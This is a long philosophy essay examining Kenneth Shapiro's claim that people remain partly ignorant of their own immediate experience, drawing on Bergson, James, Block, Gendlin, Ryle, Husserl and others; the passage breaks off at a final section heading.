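# Can Immediate Experience Be Fully Known by the One Who Has It? Shapiro's Claim and the Limits of Self-Knowledge

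## What it would mean not to know one's own experience

In philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of their own mental states, such as knowing that they are in pain, that they expect rain, or that the coffee tastes burnt to them. Many philosophers have treated it as the most secure knowledge anyone has. But the American psychologist Kenneth Shapiro holds that people always remain partly ignorant of the experience they are having, and that no method removes this ignorance. He works in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience by describing it as people live it. His claim could mean several things, some much easier to believe than others.

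Suppose someone is writing at a desk when a nearby clock begins to strike. By the time she notices, several strokes have gone by. She did not count them, and yet she can often say how many there were. The French philosopher Henri Bergson described this happening to him in *Time and Free Will* (1889). Four strokes had sounded before he noticed. When he turned his attention back to them, he found that they had run together into something like a musical phrase. To get the number he replayed the phrase in imagination with one stroke, then two, then three, and each time the whole felt wrong until he reached four. So he did know something about the strokes he had missed. Whether he knew what it had been like to hear them is a harder question, and someone who says that he did not, or not fully, may have any of five things in mind:

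- The experience was over before he examined it.
- Examining it changed it.
- It held more than words or concepts can carry.
- His judgments about it could be false.
- He had no view of its causes or its underlying nature.

These need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the other four.

### Some terms

Immediate experience is experience as a person lives through it, before turning attention to it. In the example, it is the writer's experience of the strokes while she was still writing. The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the subject to have it. Reflection is attending to or thinking about one's own experience. Introspection is any process by which a subject forms judgments about its own current mental states from the inside, such as the writer's judgment that the last stroke sounded loud to her.

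Many philosophers also believe that a conscious experience includes some awareness of itself, without a separate act of introspection. They call this pre-reflective self-awareness. The idea owes much to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that hearing a sound is an awareness of the sound and, secondarily, of the hearing itself.

Giustina, in *Varieties of Self-Apprehension*, points out that accounts of reflection usually treat attending and describing as one, although they can occur separately. Someone who tastes whisky for the first time, with no category to put it in, can still attend closely to the taste. Giustina calls this "primitive introspection", which in the terms above is reflection that does not end in a judgment. If primitive introspection exists, people may be able to attend to experiences they cannot describe.

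### The five readings

The first idea is that the experience is over before anyone examines it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James quotes the physiologist Sigmund Exner on clocks that people fail to hear. According to Exner, an unattended impression leaves an image in memory that vanishes within a few seconds unless the person attends to it. In his demonstration, one person counts the lines on a page as fast as possible while another walks about the room. When asked afterward where the second person stood, the first replies, quite definitely, that the second person walked.

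James thought that impressions as recent as these are not quite past, but belong to the earliest part of what he called the specious present, a stretch of several seconds that a person takes in directly. He also thought that some states pass too quickly to recover at all and are "shut up to their own moment". Nobody can recall exactly how it felt to say "notwithstanding", for example. If James is right, the problem of timing is mild for clock strokes but severe for the small feelings that join one thought to the next.

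A separate worry, which applies even to long-lasting experiences, is that examining an experience changes it. Brentano's example was anger, which lessens when a person sets out to observe it. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, gives a milder case. Attending to the feel of a shirt against the neck brings that feeling from the background to the foreground, which changes what it is like to wear the shirt.

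Giustina replies that such changes are slight, affecting how intense, clear or salient an experience is but not what kind of experience it is. Attention never turns a stabbing pain into the sound of a saxophone. This is fair, but it may not apply to Shapiro's claim. Giustina accepts that attention informs a person about the experience as it is under attention. The experience may have been different a moment earlier, and immediate experience is that earlier experience. In the clock example, clarity and salience also make up much of the difference between the strokes the writer missed and those she heard.

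Bergson thought that a word stores what is stable and common in people's impressions and hides what is fleeting and individual. He thought more precise words would not help, because each new word would at once impose its own stability on the sensation. Giustina makes a related point about information, which she measures by how many possibilities a message excludes. If somebody draws a ball from a box of eight numbered balls, "It is a three" excludes seven possibilities, while "It is odd" excludes only four. Similarly, a person who classifies an experience of crimson as an experience of red has excluded blue and green, but not scarlet. Her classification is correct but loses detail, just as the correct report "There were four strokes" does not contain enough to recover the musical phrase.

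Most people first take not knowing one's own experience to mean judging it falsely. Bergson describes eating a highly regarded dish and believing that he enjoys it, when a little attention would show him that he doesn't. The writer at the desk could make the same mistake by insisting that she heard three strokes or that she heard nothing before the fifth. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, hold that everyday life and experiments both supply many cases in which people can be wrong about which conscious state they are in, or about its properties.

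That leaves hidden causes and hidden natures. Even if the writer knew exactly what each stroke had been like, she would not know what had happened in her auditory nerve, or why she began paying attention at the fifth stroke and not the third. Bergson said something similar of convictions: the reasons people give for them are seldom the reasons that led them there. Few would dispute this about causes, but philosophers disagree about natures. Some believe that merely being in a conscious state reveals its whole essence to the subject, a thesis they call revelation. Rosenthal and Weisberg find it implausibly strong. A person in pain may well know that she is in pain, and know it by the painful feeling, without knowing what pain fundamentally is. If they are right, she is ignorant of something real, but she knows no less about what the pain is like. Her ignorance therefore supports Shapiro's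 claim only if the hidden nature is somehow part of the experience as she lives it.

### Ignorance, error and permanence

Being ignorant of a fact means not knowing it, while being in error means believing something false. Anyone in error on some point is also ignorant of the truth about it, but a person can be ignorant without being in error, as the crimson example shows. A psychologist who catches people in mistakes about their experience has not yet shown that anything would remain unknown once they had corrected the mistakes. And a subject who never made a mistake might still know very little, because she never claimed more than "I heard something".

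The two can also differ in scope. Giustina allows that people may be wrong about the features of an experience, but finds it inconceivable that someone could seem to have an experience while having none. Illusionists disagree. They believe that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, so they think people are in that position all the time.

Contingent ignorance is due to inattention, poor memory, or a lack of words or training, and a person could in principle reduce it. The writer's failure to count the first strokes is contingent, since she was busy. Structural ignorance follows from what experience or self-knowledge is, so no skill or method removes it. The complaint "I can't put this taste into words" can express either kind. It is contingent when a beginner says it about whisky, because experts acquire finer concepts over years. It is structural if, as Bergson says, any word freezes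 a sensation that is always changing. It is easy to argue only for contingent ignorance and then conclude that the ignorance is structural.

Some ignorance fits neither description well. If Exner is right, an unattended sound fades from memory in a few seconds, and perhaps no training can make it last much longer. That limit would be permanent for human beings, but it comes from how human memory works, and a creature whose impressions faded more slowly would not share it.

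### Having an experience and having access to it

Having an experience, knowing that one has it, and knowing what it is like are three different things. Perhaps the writer experienced the strokes from the beginning. At the fifth stroke, she learns that a clock has been striking. She may then realise that she has been hearing it, but still be unable to say how the earlier strokes sounded.

Here, philosophers most often use Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, the "what it is like" of seeing, smelling or being in pain. Block says he cannot define it without circularity, so he points to it with synonyms and examples. On his definition, a state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block does not insist on speech, because he wants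 to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

Block's example of phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness is similar to the clock example. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. As Block describes it, this person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along and became access-conscious of it at noon. He distinguishes realising that there has been a noise from realising that one has been experiencing a noise, and his example concerns only the first. Access consciousness is therefore not yet self-knowledge, because a person can reason and talk about the drill without thinking about her own hearing.

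*Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary on Block's article, denies that the drill example shows the two kinds of consciousness occurring separately, and suggests that on some readings the two terms refer to the same thing. The philosopher Kozuch notes that some researchers equate being conscious of something with being able to report on it. On that usage the writer was not conscious of the early strokes, but this conclusion follows from the definition rather than from evidence.

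A worse difficulty is that noticing a sound late doesn't show that one consciously experienced it earlier. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, considers someone who suddenly notices that a clock tower has already chimed twice. The brain may have processed the chimes without consciousness and stored them in memory. Checking one's experience doesn't help much because of the refrigerator-light problem, named for the child who thinks the light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. Schwitzgebel also says that people can fail to remember what they did experience. This is a problem for anyone, including Bergson, who uses the clock as an example of not knowing one's experience. If the writer only began to hear the clock at the fifth stroke, she had no earlier experience of it to be ignorant of.

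### Why the opposite view is attractive

Rosenthal and Weisberg trace the opposite view back to Aristotle, who said that whoever perceives also perceives that he perceives, and to Descartes, who thought that nobody can have a thought without being aware of it at that moment. The view is appealing because, although an echo, a noisy street or bad hearing can make the writer misjudge the clock, nothing seems to come between her and the way the strokes sound to her that could cause a mistake.

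The philosophy blog post *Cognitive Access* (2011) argues that to have an experience is for there to be something it is like *for the subject*, which suggests that the subject must have some kind of access to it. Block thinks that experience and access can occur separately, but grants that it is hard to imagine a conscious state that its owner could not access. Giustina adds that someone who has never felt pain can learn what it feels like from a hard blow, but not from any description, however detailed. Simply having the experience seems to bring some knowledge of it.

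Descartes's view conflicts with Shapiro's less than it first appears to. His claim, as stated, is that people are aware of every thought they have, but they could be aware of some thoughts only dimly or in part. Shapiro says only that people remain *partly* ignorant. The two views conflict if being aware of an experience means knowing everything about what it is like, and anyone who defends the closeness of experience has to decide whether to claim that much.

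### What permanent ignorance would require

A list of things that people miss, however long, does not show that their ignorance is permanent. The subject must have actually experienced something, such as a sound, and not only had their brain process and store it. They must also fail to know some fact about that experience, where "know" means something a subject could conceivably do. If fully knowing an experience meant reliving it in every detail, ignorance would follow from the definition and would not be a discovery. The ignorance must also remain after the subject's best efforts, with practice, a better vocabulary and questions asked within a second of the event. This residual ignorance is structural only if it comes from what experience or self-knowledge is, and not from the fading of human memory or the narrowness of human attention.

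The requirement that there was an experience is already hard to test, because the usual evidence for an experience is the subject's report. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, asks how anyone could separate the neural basis of experience from the machinery that produces the reports. He suggests starting from clear cases, where subjects are completely confident and nobody has reason to doubt them. Researchers would find the kinds of neural process that underlie experience in those cases, then look for the same kinds in parts of the mind whose contents may never be reported. Schwitzgebel suspects that this order is wrong, because researchers may need at least a rough idea of which processes are conscious before they can look for what those processes share. Whether people experience sounds they aren't attending to, for example, is disputed.

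A person's own examples cannot by themselves show that part of her experience is permanently unknown to her, because by the time she can describe what she missed, she knows at least some of it. Bergson could tell his readers about the musical phrase only because he had recovered it, or thought he had. Establishing permanent ignorance would take outside evidence about what the experience contained, or a general argument that something must always remain unknown.

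## Shapiro's description of what escapes reflection

In *Metaphor Making Through the Body*, Shapiro (1988) aims to help researchers who study experience find good metaphors for it. He describes how people grasp a situation before they can put it into words, and what remains of that grasp afterward. He does not argue there that anyone is permanently ignorant of anything, but both defenders and critics of that idea can find something to use in his description.

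### Knowing through the body

The lived body is the body as a person experiences it from within, as opposed to the body that a doctor examines. Shapiro uses the term broadly. Through the lived body, a child on a climbing frame senses which moves she could make next and what she could see from each new position. A squash player senses the next shot. Shapiro thinks people also sense what is happening in conversations this way, and know how to respond before they can tell themselves what is going on. He even says he has a bodily sense of the shape of his own argument.

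Shapiro draws much of this from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom perceiving a thing means in some way inhabiting it with one's body. On this view, a person who sees a lamp on a table virtually takes up the lamp's position, as if the lamp could see. She grasps what Shapiro calls "structure", the dynamic way the things in a situation push, pull, contain or block one another. She does this by a kind of enactment. Small children may actually make the movement, while in adults it is usually too slight or too imaginary to see.

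His main example is an observation by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget put a watch chain into a matchbox and left the opening too narrow for sixteen-month-old Lucienne to get it out. She groped for the chain with her fingers and failed. Then she looked at the slit and opened and shut her mouth several times, at first slightly and then wider. Immediately afterward she widened the opening and took out the chain. Shapiro argues that she must have understood that the chain was inside the box and that a larger opening would free it. Since she had no words for this, he concludes that she understood it through what her own body could do.

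This is good evidence that a child can solve a spatial problem before she can describe it, but weaker evidence about what she experienced. Piaget saw her mouth move, but she may have reached the solution by looking, with the movement only accompanying it, and she was too young to tell anyone. It is also unclear whether she was missing anything for long, since she could say that the slit was too narrow once she learned to talk.

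### What the body keeps

By the time a person reflects on an experience, it is over or fading, so she needs something else to examine. Shapiro suggests that the body, "as it were, carries the structure of a moment away with it". His example is Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which Charlie spends his day tightening nuts on an assembly line. By the end of the day he tightens anything that looks like a nut, including the bolted top of a fire hydrant, and then moves on to a policeman's jacket. His body is still ready to make that one movement, and he sees the things around him as opportunities to make it.

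Shapiro thinks that any structure can persist like this, including the structure of being angry, being alone or being the victim of a crime. A person who attends to her body can then feel the structure as a sense of a certain possible move. Charlie doesn't attend to anything, so his case shows only that a pattern can outlast the situation it came from. A person can keep such a pattern without ever asking what it was like to acquire it.

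Shapiro's description could be used to argue that part of an experience stays permanently unknown to the person who has it. While she lives through a situation, she grasps its structure by enacting it, without making it an object of thought. When she reflects later, she has only the bodily sense she has kept of it, and when she puts that into words, she picks out one aspect at a time. She could therefore lose something between the experience and the bodily sense, and again between the bodily sense and the words. Shapiro does not make this argument. Although Merleau-Ponty denied that reflection could ever be complete, Shapiro is quite hopeful in the 1988 paper, holding that the structure survives and that reflection can find it.

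### From a bodily sense to a metaphor

Three years earlier, in his book *Bodily Reflective Modes* (1985), Shapiro had published a method for finding it. Phenomenological psychologists at the time relied mainly on a method from Duquesne University, in which researchers collect people's descriptions of an experience and analyse the text. Shapiro's method starts earlier. The researcher first tries to grasp a fleeting bodily sense of what a situation means, before it has turned into an action, a concept or an image, and then expresses it in schematic drawings, metaphors and discursive language. For instance, the researcher might draw something pressing in from all sides without having to call it "anxiety".

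Shapiro refers readers to the American philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin for guidance on how to attend to the body. Gendlin developed a technique called focusing, which *Experiential Focusing and Psychotherapy* (Gendlin, 2012) describes as attending inwardly to how the body feels until a "felt sense" of some problem forms. At first there may be only a blank or a vague tension, but in less than a minute the person can feel the problem as a whole. A felt sense differs from a familiar emotion such as anger. *The Client's Client*, a text on focusing in therapy, describes it as an unclear edge, a sense of "more than one says and knows".

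In *Meaning Prior to the Separation of the Five Senses*, Gendlin (1992) gives the example of a poet stuck in an unfinished poem. She thinks of many lines, some of which seem good, but rejects them all because none is what the poem needs. Her hand turns in the air. She can't say what she is looking for, but her sense of it is definite enough to rule out every line she has tried. When the right line comes, she is no longer stuck.

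Shapiro applies this to research on depression. Suppose a subject says, "When I am depressed I feel empty." Shapiro counts "empty" as literal, even if no dictionary mentions emptiness under "depression". She is saying directly how her body is when she is depressed, not comparing herself to an empty bottle. If she keeps attending to that sense, she may recall or notice other instances of it, such as the empty chair where someone she has lost used to sit. "Depression is an empty chair" is a metaphor, but Shapiro finds it a dull one, because seeing that chair is already part of being depressed.

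While focusing on the sense of his body as empty, Shapiro suddenly has an image of himself in a theatre after the audience has left. He had entered the world of the play, and now that world has collapsed. He hesitates to leave without it, and its absence distracts him from going on with anything else. He recognises all of this from depression, but unlike depression, the feeling in the theatre soon passes, since it was only a play and he had made no real commitment to it.

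A researcher could learn from both. The likeness brings out a reluctance to go on that the word "empty" does not convey, and the difference suggests asking what depressed people had been committed to. Shapiro can also tell a fresh metaphor from another memory of being depressed. The theatre resonates with his bodily sense but also surprises and puzzles him, whereas the empty chair does not surprise him at all.

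### The experience or its trace

Even if the theatre image fits perfectly, it fits the bodily sense that Shapiro has while reflecting. He cannot compare the image with the depression as he lived through it, so the fit is evidence about that experience only if his body has kept the experience's structure accurately. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, would have worried less about this. According to Welton, in *Touching Hands*, Husserl believed that people who reflect on their consciousness have it before them transparently and adequately. Welton thinks Husserl was mistaken, and Shapiro's account gives some reason to agree, because a sense that someone has to wait for and then put into words is hardly transparent.

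Still, people can know things by their traces. Someone who finds the street wet in the morning knows that it rained in the night, because she has had many chances to learn what makes streets wet. Bergson's count of the clock's strokes could also be checked. He replayed the strokes until the number felt right, much as Shapiro waits for an image to resonate, and anyone who had been listening could have told him whether four was correct. Nobody can check the empty theatre like this. If people used Shapiro's method on events that others had recorded, and usually got them right, they would have some reason to trust it elsewhere, at least about facts like the number of strokes.

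Two of Shapiro's own examples raise problems for his account. He suggests that people who refuse to acknowledge stress may end up living it as a headache, having forgotten what brought it on. Something from a situation then remains in the body, but the person can't tell which situation it came from. He also describes a book by a computer programmer whose program paired subjects and predicates at random, and the result passed as highly metaphoric poetry. Shapiro invites readers to pair "love" with any predicates they like, and says that virtually all the pairs will pass as metaphors and some will seem deep. But if people can find a likeness in almost any pair, perhaps Shapiro made up the likeness between depression and the theatre after the image had occurred to him.

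Shapiro's partial answer is that people trying to understand someone else's metaphor often notice first that the two things don't go together, and only then look for a likeness, whereas he felt the resonance of the theatre metaphor before he noticed its oddity. He also expects random pairs to satisfy people less than pairs that come from attending to the body. This is plausible, and a researcher could easily test it by asking people who have been depressed to rate both kinds of metaphor without telling them which is which. Shapiro reports no such comparison. Even if people rated the theatre metaphor higher, that would show only that it suits depression as people generally remember it, not that he had recovered what any particular hour of his own depression was like.

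Gendlin offers better evidence that a bodily sense limits what people are willing to say about it. He prints part of a therapy session in which a patient says that the noise outside is like darts hitting her body, and that her life has no meaning. The therapist asks whether this is about her father. She falls silent, then says no, and after another silence it comes to her that this is about her mother. Later he repeats something she has said but leaves out the word "maybe", and she corrects him. A patient who accepted anything that sounded good would not reject his suggestion or correct his wording. Toward the end she feels the noisy part of herself as a house on stilts, which no longer presses on a sore place underneath.

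Gendlin cites many studies in which patients who took more steps of this kind did better in therapy. These results support using the technique, but they give little reason to believe what patients say about their past experience. Therapy can succeed because a person finds a new way to live with something, even without an accurate account of how she felt before.

Gendlin says that the poet's new line was not already there in the blank, and that the patient's steps did not already exist in her or in the therapist. A good line takes up the felt sense and changes it, which he calls carrying it forward. On this view, the earlier experience may have had no definite content for the words to match or miss. If so, Shapiro is wrong to treat reflection as finding a structure that the body has kept. The claim of permanent ignorance would also be doubtful, because nobody can be ignorant of a fact that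 doesn't exist. To defend that claim, Shapiro has to show that the experience had a definite character of its own and explain why no description could ever get it right.

### Whether the method reduces the ignorance

If Shapiro's method works, it leaves people less ignorant of their experience than before. Someone who could say only that she felt bad can now say that she felt empty, and then that she could not bring herself to leave something that was already over. That part of her ignorance was therefore contingent. This is compatible with the claim that some ignorance always remains, but it raises the question of what kind of ignorance that is.

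There can always be something left to find out without there being anything that nobody could ever find out. A person who is counting always has more numbers to reach, but she could reach any given whole number by counting long enough. Gendlin's description of the felt sense fits the idea that there is always something left to find out. He asks his reader to notice her sense of sitting there reading. She finds that it includes the other things she decided not to do, her attitude to what she is reading, whom she might talk to about it, and the situation coming up next. She finds more in each of these when she attends to it, so she would never finish, even though nothing on Gendlin's list is out of her reach.

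Roden gives better candidates for the second idea in *Nature's Dark Domain*. He argues that some features of experience are "dark", meaning that the people who have them cannot grasp them by intuition. One example is the very fine discriminations people make in perception. Two shades of red may look different side by side, yet a person who later sees one alone may be unable to say which it is. Roden's other example is the structure of people's awareness of time.

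Shapiro's method seems badly suited to the two reds. A sense of a possible move might preserve the fact that something was closed, heavy or about to fall, but it is hard to think of a move that would preserve the difference between neighbouring shades. If so, a person can keep much of a moment's structure and still lose a good deal of its phenomenal character. But the loss of a particular shade, like the fading of an unattended sound, may be due only to the limits of human memory. Awareness of time is a more promising case for Shapiro, since any creature that reflects has to do so in time.

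### The objection about language

One reviewer of *Bodily Reflective Modes* thought that Shapiro distinguished too sharply between the structures of bodily experience and those of language. The reviewer agreed with him, though, that followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who explained meaning through the ways people use words, had overstated their position. The objection matters because Shapiro calls the meaning that the body bears "prelinguistic". It is easy to see why words would always leave something out if bodily experience and language have quite different structures, but much less obvious if language already runs through bodily experience.

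Gendlin, whom Shapiro follows on how to attend to the body, is closer to the reviewer on this point. He says the poet's blank is "not a bit pre-verbal". She has to understand each line to reject it, and she can keep track of what she is looking for only by rereading the lines she has already written. He also thinks nobody can cleanly separate her sense of the poem into language, body and situation.

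Shapiro could point to Lucienne, who seems to have understood the matchbox without words. But the adults he wants to study have been talking for most of their lives, and what is true of a toddler with a matchbox may not be true of an adult with depression. He would do better to drop the word "prelinguistic" and claim only that an adult's sense of a situation may be full of language and still go beyond anything she has managed to say, as the poet's does. That is enough for his method, but it doesn't show that she can never fully know her experience, because she may later find words for what she has not yet said. Shapiro also seems to accept that an ordinary word can sometimes fit very well, since he calls "empty" a direct and literal description of the body in depression.

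### What people can learn by describing

The example of the stuck poet does show that people can be aware of more than they can currently say, and a single honest case is enough to refute anyone who denies this. First-person description is also fairly good at ruling things out, as when the patient in therapy rejects the suggestion about her father.

It is much worse at showing that a description of a past experience is correct. *The Phenomenological Approach in Social Science* points out that people describing their past experience have to rely on memory and select what to include, since no science can aim at a photographic copy of experience, and such a copy would be useless anyway. Selection makes every description incomplete. But one person may include what another leaves out, so this kind of incompleteness doesn't make any feature of experience unknowable.

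The claim is also hard to state, because anyone who says that reflection misses part of an experience has to refer to the experience as it was before she reflected on it, and it is not obvious how she can. In *Phenomenology of the Implicit*, Bartlett (1975) approaches the relation between pre-reflective awareness and reflection in a similar way, by asking what must be in place before reference is possible. Shapiro's account suggests that a person can refer to the experience as whatever left her with this bodily sense, just as the police can look for whoever left a footprint while knowing almost nothing about him. She can then say, without contradicting herself, that the experience had features she does not know. But the police may later find out who left the footprint, and Shapiro would need a further reason to show that the person could never learn those features.

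## Arguments that reflection cannot catch the experience it is about

Shapiro's account gives no general reason why reflection should always leave something out, but philosophers have proposed such reasons since at least 1830. They have argued that a mind cannot watch itself, that reflection comes too late, and that reflecting on an experience changes it into something else. If any of these arguments succeeds, some ignorance of one's own experience is built into reflection, and a better memory or a larger vocabulary would not remove it.

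### One mind in two roles

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wanted to keep psychology out of the sciences, because the psychologists of his day relied on inner observation. In the first lesson of his *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830), he argued roughly as follows:

1. An observer must be distinct from what it observes.
2. When a person tries to observe her own thinking, the organ that observes is the same organ that thinks.
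3. So she cannot observe her own thinking.

Comte applied this argument only to the intellect. He allowed that people can observe their own passions to some extent, because he believed the passions are located in different organs from observation. So the argument depends on anatomy. If one part of the brain can monitor what another part is doing, the second premise is false for thinking too.

John Stuart Mill replied in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865). He thought that a mind can attend to several things at once, and that dividing attention weakens it but does not make self-observation impossible. More importantly, a person can study a thought through memory just after having it, while the impression is still fresh. Mill believed that most of our best knowledge of our own thinking comes this way. Someone who has just finished a calculation knows directly that she was calculating, whereas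 a sleepwalker has to work out what he did in the night from its results.

Mill's appeal to memory is enough to defeat Comte, who thought that inner observation of the intellect was worthless, but it doesn't show that memory keeps everything. A person who has just added two numbers can usually say which numbers they were and whether she carried a one, but she may be able to say little about what carrying it was like. Mill has replaced a logical barrier with a question about how good memory is, and any ignorance that comes from poor memory is contingent.

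### Arriving too late

James agreed with Comte that no mental state is its own object while it is present, and with Mill that people can look back a moment later. But he thought that looking back works badly for some states. Thinking, he said, is like the life of a bird, with flights as well as perchings, and the flights cause the trouble:

1. Some parts of thinking are passages from one thought to another, and exist only while the thinking moves.
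2. To examine a passage, a person must either stop it or wait until it is over.
3. If she stops it, it is no longer a passage. If she waits, she has reached the next thought, which is so much more vivid that it hides the way she got there.
4. So she cannot examine the passage as it was.

James compared trying to catch experience through reflection to grabbing a spinning top to catch its motion, or trying to turn up a gas lamp fast enough to see what darkness looks like.

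The lamp image makes the argument look stronger than it is. Light removes darkness as a matter of logic, but whether attention removes the feeling of moving from one thought to the next is a question of fact. People also know what a dark room looks like from having sat in one, without having to turn up the lamp quickly enough to see the darkness. Similarly, if a person is already aware of the transition between thoughts while she is in it, and remembers it for even a second, she doesn't need to turn her attention to it while it is happening.

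James can't have thought these feelings wholly unknowable, since he said that people should speak of a feeling of "and", a feeling of "if" and a feeling of "but" as readily as a feeling of blue. He also complained that psychologists who demanded to be shown such feelings were as unfair as Zeno, who asked where a moving arrow is and concluded that it doesn't move. His argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that nobody can hold these feelings still and inspect them at leisure. That limits what people can find out about them, but someone may still know that she had such a feeling and how it differed from another.

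### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a purely logical version of the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), under the title "The Systematic Elusiveness of 'I'". It takes three steps, which the writer at her desk can go through:

1. She thinks, "I was slow to notice that clock." This comment is about her noticing, and not about itself.
2. She thinks, "That was a harsh thing to say to myself." This second comment is about the first one, and again not about itself.
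3. She can comment on the second comment too, but only by making a third. However long she continues, there is no comment yet on her latest comment.

What follows? There are two candidates, and they sound alike:

- At every moment, there is some act that she has not yet examined.
- There is some act that she can never examine.

If *U(a, t)* means that a person has not examined act *a* by time *t*, the first claim is that for every *t* there is an *a* such that *U(a, t)*. The second claim is that there is an *a* such that *U(a, t)* for every *t* at which she could have examined it. Only the first follows, just as someone who is counting never runs out of numbers but can reach any one of them.

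Ryle recognized that whatever one comment leaves out can be the subject of the next. He used the example of a book review, which a second critic can review, and a third critic can then review the second's review. An editor could publish a review of any given review, but at least one review would always remain unreviewed.

The writer will eventually fall asleep or die, so she will never examine her last comment. But she could have examined it if she had stayed awake a little longer, so this ignorance is contingent. The regress also doesn't support the claim that immediate experience is permanently unknown, because it leaves out her latest comment, not the clock strokes. For all Ryle says, she might have learned everything about what the strokes were like from her first comment.

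In *Radical self-awareness*, Galen Strawson denies that the regress has to begin. The thought "I'm now thinking a puzzling thought" is arguably about itself, he says, and the person starts the regress only when she tries to make sure that she has succeeded. He also doubts Ryle's claim that a hunter cannot catch himself, since a detective with partial amnesia may deduce that she committed the crime she is investigating.

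The detective is a poor counterexample because she catches herself as she was on the night of the crime, and Ryle never denied that people can do that. The puzzling thought is a better counterexample, but a thought can refer to itself without giving much information about itself, and all we learn from this one is that it is puzzling. Strawson concedes that such thoughts are not a good way to become aware of oneself in the present, and prefers a way that doesn't involve them.

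### The elusive self

Ryle was trying to explain why people feel that "I" stands for something that always slips away from them. Many philosophers have had this feeling. David Hume reported that when he looked into himself he found heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, but never a self that had them. His report counts more against the view that people cannot fully know their experience than for it, because he found the experiences without difficulty.

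Howell (2010), in *Subjectivity and the Elusiveness of the Self*, separates the question of whether a person can be aware of her self from the question of whether she can be aware of her experiences. He defends the thesis that the self is *particularly* unavailable to a person's own awareness, which would be false if her sensations were just as hard to find. Critics reply that people see a table by seeing its colour and shape, even though nobody sees it apart from its properties. In the same way, they argue, a person could be aware of herself by being aware of her pains and thoughts, which are properties of her.

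Howell answers that perceiving a property is not always enough for perceiving the thing that has it. Someone who listens to a recording of a Brahms concerto perceives something about the record, but not the record itself. If she looks at its round shape, she does perceive the record, because the roundness appears to her as part of it. He thinks experiences are like the music. A sensation of red normally directs a person's attention to the apple she is looking at. She can also study the sensation, but then it appears as something in front of her, not as part of the self that is studying it. If Hume had found a low hum that accompanied all his thoughts, he would have had no reason to believe that he was the hum.

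Howell's claims about the self presuppose that people are aware of their sensations, so a person could accept those claims and still think her pains completely knowable. But she should worry about his claim that a sensation stops appearing as part of her subjectivity when she studies it, because if he is right, studying the sensation changes how it appears. Howell adds that she never doubts the sensation is hers, but she knows this as a fact about herself, without finding a self that has it.

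### Reflection as dissection

The German philosopher Paul Natorp made that worry into a general objection to phenomenology. His main statement of it is in his *General Psychology* (1912), and it goes something like this:

1. Immediate experience is subjective, and it flows without stopping.
2. To reflect on something is to make it an object, and to describe it is to fix it under general concepts.
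3. An object that someone has fixed in this way is neither subjective nor flowing.
4. So reflection never reaches immediate experience as a person lives it.

Natorp thought psychologists could study experience only indirectly, by starting from the objective world that people perceive and think about, then reconstructing the subjective life behind it.

The third premise is false if it means only that a fixed description cannot be true of something that moves. The sentence "The river is flowing" is fixed, but it can be true of a moving river. Natorp needs the stronger claim that a person who reflects no longer has the moving thing before her and has only a still picture to describe.

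Husserl can reply to this with his account of time. When a person hears the third note of a melody, the first two have stopped sounding, but she is still aware of them as having just sounded. Otherwise she would hear single notes and never a tune. Husserl called this retention. It differs from recalling the notes later because she does not have to do anything to bring them back. If the writer turns her attention to her hearing just after a stroke, she still retains both the stroke and her hearing of it, so she can compare her description with what she retains.

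But retention can only keep what was there. If she was not conscious of hearing the stroke at the time, retaining it afterward would not change that. Husserl therefore also accepted pre-reflective self-awareness, holding that every experience is conscious as it happens. In a passage that Welton translates, he denies that this leads to an infinite regress, because the inner awareness of an experience is not a further experience that would need an awareness of its own. On this view, reflection discovers something the person was already acquainted with. Welton warns, however, that being aware of a mental act is not yet grasping its features.

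In *Ideas I* (1913), Husserl also replied that critics who say reflection alters experience are claiming to know what the experience was like before it was altered, which they could know only by reflecting. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects reflection completely, but it doesn't work against a critic who trusts reflection on some points and not on others, or who has evidence from outside reflection.

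Husserl was less confident about how much reflection could take in. At first he held that feelings, unlike physical things, have no hidden sides. An animal that looks like a raccoon may turn out to be the neighbour's cat when it turns round, but a feeling can't surprise anyone in that way. Yet Welton points out that Husserl wrote in the same book that nobody ever perceives an experience completely, because its earlier phases have passed and are available only in retention or recollection. Nor can a person perceive the whole stream of her experience by swimming along with it. Husserl later restricted the original claim, in his own copy of the book, to each point of the present.

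So nobody is ever aware of the whole of an hour-long headache at once, because experience takes time. The same would hold for any creature whose experience takes time. This is as good a candidate for a structural limit as any in this debate, but not a very damaging one. As with Ryle's comments, some part is always missing, but each part may still be one that the person could have attended to while it was present or just after.

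Martin Heidegger, who had worked closely with Husserl, was less willing to dismiss Natorp. In lectures in Freiburg in 1919, he agreed that Husserl's kind of reflection takes a theoretical attitude that drains the life out of experience. He asked his students to consider how they saw the lectern when they came in. They saw, all at once, the place from which someone would speak to them. They didn't first see brown surfaces, then a box, and then a lectern, because only theory breaks the experience up into surfaces.

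Heidegger rejected the second premise. People already understand what they are doing as they do it, and he thought a philosopher could follow this understanding and put it into words that point to the experience without classifying it. He added that Natorp's own method had the same problem, because reconstructing experience also requires making an object of it.

This seems right about the lectern. "The place where the speaker stands" is closer to what the students saw than "a brown box", and they could choose the better phrase without stopping to inspect their sensations. But it is unclear how anyone could tell whether a description went along with an experience or only sounded as though it did. Shapiro's empty theatre had the same problem. Heidegger's answer is also more about what the lectern meant to the students than about, say, the exact brown they saw.

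### Why the reduction is never complete

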